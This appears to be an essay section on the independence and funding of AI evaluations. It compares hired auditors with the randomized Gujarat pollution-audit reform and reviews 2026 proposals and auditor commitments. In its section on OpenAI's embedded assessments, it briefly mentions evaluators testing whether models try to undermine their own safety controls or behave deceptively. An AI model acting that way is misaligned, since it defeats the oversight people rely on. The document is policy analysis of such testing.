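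## Can deployers rely on evaluations that developers pay for?

A developer can pay for a test and recover the cost from its customers, which avoids most of the trouble of collecting money from deployers. If the maker of the tool in the fifty-hospital example pays $130,000 for a test and raises its price by $2,600 per hospital, every hospital that buys the tool helps cover the cost. That includes hospitals abroad, which could read the results for free if a government had paid for the test.

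This works best for developers with many customers. A company with five customers would have to add $26,000 to each bill for the same test, and a developer that gives its model away can't recover the cost this way. Developers can also contribute free access to their models. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should let outside evaluators test those models free of charge, according to Fortune (2026).

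The hospitals still have to believe the result, and a developer that pays for a test usually also picks who does it.

### Why an evaluator might go easy on its client

Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of $30,000 on each test and expects to test the developer's next four versions if the developer stays happy. If it truthfully reports that the current version is bad, it loses $120,000 in future profit. If it passes the bad version and somebody finds out, it loses $500,000 of business from other clients. Honesty is therefore more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above 24%. For AI systems the chance is probably lower, because outsiders seldom repeat one another's tests.

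Many evaluators would tell the truth even when paid by the developer. But a developer that dislikes the results can take its next test to another firm, so over time lenient evaluators get more of the work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also point to less obvious ties, since assessors may still hold shares in an AI company that once employed them, or may hope for a job at the company they are assessing.

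An evaluator can mislead buyers without reporting anything false. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow test and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The problem is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in making buyers choosy about evaluators.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

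The best evidence on whether anyone can fix this comes from factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm they hire and pay. The state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could disqualify auditors who cheated. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all described the audits as unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that typically cost around $800 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

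The researchers and the regulator then changed the rules for a randomly chosen 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, the researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones, from about $700 for the least accurate quarter to $1,050 for the most accurate half. The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors.

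Those hired auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat readings put 59% of the same plants over it. The auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit 73% of the time, compared with 19% for the repeat readings. Many auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

Across all pollutants, auditors at the plants under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where it was randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee. So the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest firms.

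About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution most. They had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

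False reporting continued under the new rules, with 39% of the particle readings falling just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues also introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. And if the fee is too low, auditors can't afford to take the measurements.

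### What a pass would be worth to a hospital

The Gujarat figures imply that auditors hired by the plants passed about two in three of the readings that should have failed, and that auditors under the new rules passed about one in seven. The table applies those rates to the fifty-hospital example, where an untested tool has a 60% chance of being good. It assumes that every good tool passes.

| Kind of evaluator | Bad tools that pass | Chance that a tool that passes is good | Value of the test to one hospital |
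|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | None | 100% | $120,000 |
| As honest as Gujarat's under the new rules | 1 in 7 | 91% | $103,000 |
| As honest as those the plants hired | 2 in 3 | 69% | $40,000 |

Even the worst of these tests is somewhat useful to a hospital that knows how often bad tools pass it. But a hospital that treats a 69% chance as proof may cancel the silent trial that would have caught the problem.

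Nobody knows the true rates for AI evaluators, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But the incentive carries over, since an AI evaluator hired by a developer also wants to be hired again. The finding that official certification did not keep hired auditors honest carries over too.

Repeat checks might work even better for AI than for pollution. A plant's emissions change between visits, but a second evaluator can run the same test on the same version of a model if the developer keeps that version available and the first evaluator recorded the settings. But a pollution limit is a single number, whereas evaluators often disagree about what counts as a failure for a chatbot. A mismatch between two tests may therefore be an honest difference of opinion, and paying evaluators by how well their results match could push them all towards the same definition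 of failure.

The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether companies would pay into one. The law required the plants to submit audits, and the regulator could close those that didn't, yet about 30% submitted no report in a given year.

### Proposals that separate the payer from the choice

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, is the closest proposal to the Gujarat design. It proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and decide which auditor examines which developer. Developers that chose to take part would pay a fee to finance the audits and help new audit firms get started. The federation prefers private auditors under public supervision partly because it expects recent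 Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence of federal agencies.

The weakness of a scheme where developers pay for evaluations is that they can choose not to join. A developer that knows its product is bad would rather not pay for an evaluation that would show it. If most developers had joined, buyers could treat a refusal as a warning. In the first few years, though, a hospital couldn't tell whether a developer was hiding a bad product or just hadn't joined yet.

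Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that the largest AI companies would set up. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would select and pay the assessors, replace them after a set period so that none became dependent on one company, and give them a protected way to report interference. It is meant to assess general-purpose models for systemic risks, so it is unlikely to pay for a hospital's silent trial. For comparison, a company that spends $40 billion would contribute $20 million, enough for 800 silent trials at the earlier rough figure of $25,000 each.

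A voluntary fund also moves the free-rider problem from deployers to developers. If the assessments make customers trust AI in general, a developer that pays nothing also benefits. Limiting the assessments to contributors' models would give each developer a reason to join, but only if customers ask for the assessments.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance, based on what an auditor can see and how sure it can be of its conclusions. The first matches the best of current practice. At the second, auditors get more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. The top two are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. To protect auditors' independence, the paper calls for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies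 from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between AI companies and audit firms. It leaves open how to pay for audits, but calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit.

Their plan also includes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This is closer to Gujarat's repeat visits than accreditation alone, because the body would check the auditors' finished work.

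The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from a group of evaluation organisations, signed by more than a hundred people, about evaluators who work inside an AI company. The signatories would let companies choose their evaluators, within limits. An AI company should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and their funding should continue if they reach an unflattering conclusion. Companies should use several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree. Companies could black out sensitive details of a report, but only for a limited time.

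The table compares these plans with the parts of the Gujarat reform.

| Plan | Who picks the evaluator | How the money reaches the evaluator | Check on the evaluator's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Researchers, at random | Flat fee from a central pool | Repeat readings, then pay by accuracy |
| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Fees from developers that opt in | Accreditation and government oversight |
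| Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | Companies' contributions to the fund | Approved methods and a second pair of eyes |
| Brundage and colleagues | The company, on standard terms | Still to be settled | A body that audits the auditors |
| AI Evaluator Forum | The company | Any source, if pay doesn't depend on findings | Several evaluators who can disagree in public |

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the non-profit Fathom, describes a different design, in which the government sets safety standards and licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies that opt in get a trusted label and more legal certainty. If developers can choose their checker, this looks much like Gujarat before the reform, where certified auditors competed for plants' business. The legal benefit could make the problem worse, because companies that want protection from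 lawsuits would have more reason to choose a lenient checker. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### How strict can independence rules be?

The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard for independence, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of gaps. The AEF-1 checklist covers evaluation staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not staff who recently left the developer or are about to join it. The scientific journal PNAS asks researchers to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator in an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still correctly recorded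 no simultaneous employment.

He also points out that the standard forbids the developer from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

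Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), traces how often the same people and charities appear among the forum's members. He openly scorns the view, common among those charities, that AI threatens human survival. A shared outlook is a different problem from a financial tie to the developer, and in this case it might make evaluators harsher, but it would still affect what they choose to test.

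He also objects that an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test its systems again. This objection is harder to answer, because a charity can pay the evaluator instead but can't grant access. Evaluators may therefore soften a report to keep their access. Assigning evaluators at random would solve this only if developers had to give access to whoever was assigned.

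Stricter rules would also disqualify many of the people who know the systems best, and such people are already scarce. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more wanted to join the reformed scheme than it needed, but the AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members. If six developers each brought in four outside organisations, they would need 24 teams, or two from every member, and most members would be working for rival developers. Other firms can do some of this work, and Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly, but quick growth brings in inexperienced auditors.

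The cost of evaluation is less of a problem for the largest developers than for others. Desai warns that assurance will leave gaps across the market if smaller firms can't afford it, and a hospital may well buy its note-taking software from one of those firms. Koivula and Tlaie suggest basing developers' contributions on their spending. This would spare small developers most of the cost, but someone else would then have to pay for testing their products.

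Pooled funds also raise antitrust problems, since competition law limits agreements between rivals. Companies that jointly decide which tests to buy, and at what price, could set requirements that newcomers can't afford. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. A clearinghouse set up by Congress would probably face less legal risk, but the companies paying its fees would lobby it, and the government could pressure it.

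### The auditors due by December 31

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December the companies agreed on dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each will set up its own team to oversee the safety of its models, and engage an outside auditor, by December 31. They will have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day.

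These dates cover hiring an auditor but not what the auditor must deliver. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Each company also chooses its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did.

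OpenAI has gone further than the accord's wording requires. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four outside organisations that would work on OpenAI's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which helps readers judge a report because they can see what the evaluators couldn't examine.

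The access is narrower than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of his pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

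### Could a hospital use the reports?

The accord's dated commitments don't include publishing what an auditor finds. Some of the evaluators at OpenAI plan to publish, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what readers can expect from its six weeks on site. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a hospital that buys the system in the meantime won't know about the flaw.

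The evaluation's subject matter is a bigger obstacle than the delay. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. If it finds that they do, a hospital can put more trust in OpenAI's own figures on those behaviours, but it still won't learn how often note-taking software built on the model leaves out a drug allergy. Epic, which makes the sepsis alarm, didn't sign the accord.

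Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing whole companies. For buyers, such an audit has the same drawback as the Joint Commission's certificate for hospitals, because it covers an organisation's practices more than any one product. Their plan also lets companies publish a summary and keep the full report for their boards, executives and some regulators. But they want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change, so a buyer could at least see whether a report covers the version on offer.

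Some assurance covers something closer to what deployers buy. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. It combines an examination of a supplier's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agent. The supplier normally hires the assessor for such an examination, so a buyer should ask who designed the tests and what the assessor left out.

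Large buyers can use their contracts to change the terms of evaluations that developers pay for. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI they purchase, especially for health and defence. A buyer the size of the General Services Administration could also insist on choosing the auditor from a list and seeing the full report, while the developer pays. A single hospital can ask for the same terms, but a developer loses far less by refusing it.
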